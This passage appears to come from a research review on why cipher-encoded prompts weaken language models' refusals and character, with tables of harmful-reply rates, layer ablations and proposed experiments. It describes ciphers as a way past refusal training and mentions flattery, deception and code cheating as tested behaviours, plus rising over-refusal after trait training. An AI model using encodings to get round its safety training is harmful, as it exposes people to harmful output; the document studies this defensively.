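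Marks and colleagues are confident that their theory describes an important part of how assistants behave now, but not that it is complete or will still hold under heavier post-training. One alternative they consider is that post-training might create a *router*, a simple mechanism that selects which persona to enact. This matters for ciphers because such a simple mechanism may work badly on text unlike the training data. If the router failed on ciphered text, the model would enact the wrong persona, and from outside this would look the same as a missing habit.

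### Concepts shared between languages

If a network converts different languages into shared internal concepts, and trained traits attach to those concepts, then character should survive in any encoding the network converts well and fade gradually as conversion gets worse.

The best evidence concerns refusal. Wang and colleagues found that a refusal direction taken from one language works in many others, but their title limits the claim to "safety-aligned" languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* explains that a language counts as safety-aligned only if the model already refuses most harmful requests in it. Outside safety, Yoo and colleagues cite Maraia and colleagues (2026), who found that activation directions derived from English logic problems also worked in other languages. Yoo and colleagues' own axes for the assistant persona were only partly shared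 across languages.

For ciphers, Li and colleagues looked at where in the network the conversion happens. They had taught Llama 3 8B the cipher by training small add-on modules in each of its 32 layers. Afterwards they switched the modules off in blocks and tested the model on 300 exam questions. The figures are percentages:

| Modules switched off | Question decoded | Correct in cipher | Correct in plain text |
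|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.3 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| layers 0–7 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| layers 8–15 | 67.7 | 11.3 | 53.7 |
| layers 16–23 | 70.0 | 24.3 | 55.3 |
| layers 24–31 | 74.3 | 36.0 | 53.0 |

The model reads the cipher in its early layers, which fits the idea that it converts the text into ordinary concepts. But switching off the later modules lowered its score by between a third and four fifths, when they should hardly matter if conversion were the full explanation. The model may have needed them only to write its answer in cipher. Li and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with early decoding followed by ordinary processing, and they don't claim that the model represents the two forms of a message in the same way.

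There is an obvious objection. If the model recovers the meaning well enough to pass an exam, why doesn't it recover enough to refuse?

The two tasks may not need the same thing. Suppose a cipher multiplies every internal signal by some factor $s$ between 0 and 1. In a multiple-choice question the model picks the option with the highest score $z_i$, and shrinking all the scores equally doesn't change which is highest:

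$$\arg\max_i \, s z_i = \arg\max_i \, z_i.$$

Refusal might instead require the signal for harm, $h$, to exceed some threshold $t$. With $h = 10$ and $t = 6$, the model refuses in plain text. If the cipher halves the signal to 5, the model complies, although it would answer every exam question as before. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows that a model can stop refusing without losing skill or changing persona. Li and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless requests less well in cipher than in plain text, which is consistent with a weaker signal.

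This simple version doesn't explain flattery. Choosing between the user's answer and the correct one is also a comparison, so shrinking both scores equally would not change the choice. Either the cipher weakens some signals more than others, or something other than a weakened signal made the models side with users.

### Restating the message in plain words

A model might also keep its character intact and only need to restate a message in familiar words before acting on it, as in deliberative alignment. If so, its behavior should depend less on the cipher than on whether it writes out the restatement first.

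Li and colleagues' tests mostly bear this out for refusal, on HarmBench as well as on their main set of harmful requests. The percentages of harmful replies on HarmBench, after harmless lessons, were:

| Model | Plain text, no restating | Cipher, no restating | Plain text, restating | Cipher, restating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.7 | 46.0 | 5.0 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 9.7 | 48.0 | 8.0 | 12.7 |

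Restating the request closed about 60% of the gap between plain text and cipher for Llama and nearly 90% for Gemma. Even then, Llama gave harmful replies about four times as often in cipher as in plain text. It may have decoded some requests wrongly, or still having to reply in cipher may have affected its replies. Nobody appears to have repeated the test for flattery.

Restatement competes less directly with the other explanations than they do with one another, because each of them can account for why it works. Plain English could make the usual refusal openings likely again, signal that the ordinary assistant is speaking, or strengthen the concept of harm. The success of restatement does show that these two models could still use their refusal training.

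### How far trained values reach

Two experiments at OpenAI tested how far trained values generalize, though neither used encodings. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model directly on good conduct in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They generated realistic conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, to test 15 traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply, and the model was rewarded for meeting them. These conversations made up 5% of its reinforcement learning. A comparison model got the same amount of training, but only on ordinary tasks.

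The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered deception, cheating on code, flattery and other behavior. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant gain on any of ten tests. The improvement therefore came from the reward rather than from exposure to the subject matter.

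The trained model did become more cautious. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But when neither model refused, the trained one still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

OpenAI's alignment documents, from March 2026, had a much narrower effect. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, such as invented news reports and film plots, in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI behaves badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions about similar situations, the models ranked as expected, with the copy trained on good behaviour first and the copy trained on bad behaviour last. On most chat tests the two sets of documents produced similar scores, and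 on one test the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. The three models' average scores on agent tests didn't differ significantly.

The experiments differ in at least two ways that could explain this. First, the document training taught the model to predict text describing what other AIs do, while the beneficial-trait training had the model write its own replies and rewarded the good ones. Second, the documents came before a long course of reasoning training, which may have overwritten their effect, while the trait training ran alongside ordinary reinforcement learning until the end. The experiments also used different models and amounts of data, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

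The trait result is hard to explain if trained values are only surface habits, because advice about medicines and cheating in code have few words in common. It fits the persona selection model, and Jagadeesh and colleagues present it partly in those terms. The document result fits less well. Marks and colleagues recommend giving models stories about admirable AIs, but here such stories mostly did no more good than stories about bad ones. Perhaps a model can learn how AIs in stories behave without concluding that its own assistant is one of them.

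Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared many OpenAI models on existing alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, though a single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. The tests have something in common, but most of what they measure varies separately, so a model could plausibly lose one part of its character in cipher and keep another.

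These results all concern transfer between subjects, such as from medicine to programming, where the text keeps the familiar form that a cipher removes. The closest result to the cipher case comes from putting the models under pressure with a prompt that told them to act as a bad medical adviser. The prompt lowered the comparison model's average score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. If the training entrenched a persona, it should also offer some protection against a cipher that comes with a bad role. Running both models through a cipher test would be a simple way to find out.

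### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Current results can't distinguish between these explanations because their predictions overlap so much. When Li and colleagues transplanted plain-text activations into a cipher run, refusals came back. But the transplant could have carried a tendency to open with an apology, the usual persona and a strong signal of harm all at once. Teaching a model to refuse in cipher is just as ambiguous, since it might build a new opening habit, show the model that the assistant persona stays careful in cipher, or connect a faint signal of harm more firmly to refusal.

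Researchers could test whether a model behaves differently in cipher because it infers a different persona or because it lacks its usual habits for opening a reply. After identical harmless lessons in the cipher, one prompt would present it as the code of a children's puzzle club and another as that of a smuggling ring. Researchers would also run both stories in plain English, since a story about smugglers could affect the model by itself. If the model infers a persona, the puzzle club story should bring its conduct in cipher close to its conduct in plain English. If it lacks the habits, refusals should stay weak in both stories, because the enciphered opening is equally unfamiliar in each.

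An experiment with two ciphers could help distinguish opening habits from shared concepts. A model would learn both ciphers from harmless examples, then practise refusing in only one. Refusal should carry over to the other cipher if practice strengthened the link between the concept of harm and refusal, but not if it only built a habit of producing particular tokens, because those tokens differ between the ciphers. The persona account also predicts some transfer, so this experiment wouldn't separate it from shared concepts.

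To tell that pair apart, researchers need a model with public weights and a finer version of the transplant. They would restore only the model's position on the Assistant Axis in some cipher runs, and only the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests in others, after removing any overlap between the two directions. Each run would include harmful requests and a harmless request for frank advice, such as the one about the café plan. If a change of persona causes the failures, restoring the persona should bring back both refusal and frankness. If the cause is a weak harm signal, restoring that signal should bring back refusal, but the model should still flatter the user.

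One extra experimental condition would be enough to test the persona explanation against the restatement explanation. Before replying in cipher, the model would write either an accurate plain-English version of the request or an unrelated English sentence of the same length, say about the weather. If the unrelated sentence restored most refusals, writing in English would be enough to bring back the usual assistant. If only the accurate version did, the model would need the meaning of the request in familiar words to refuse it.
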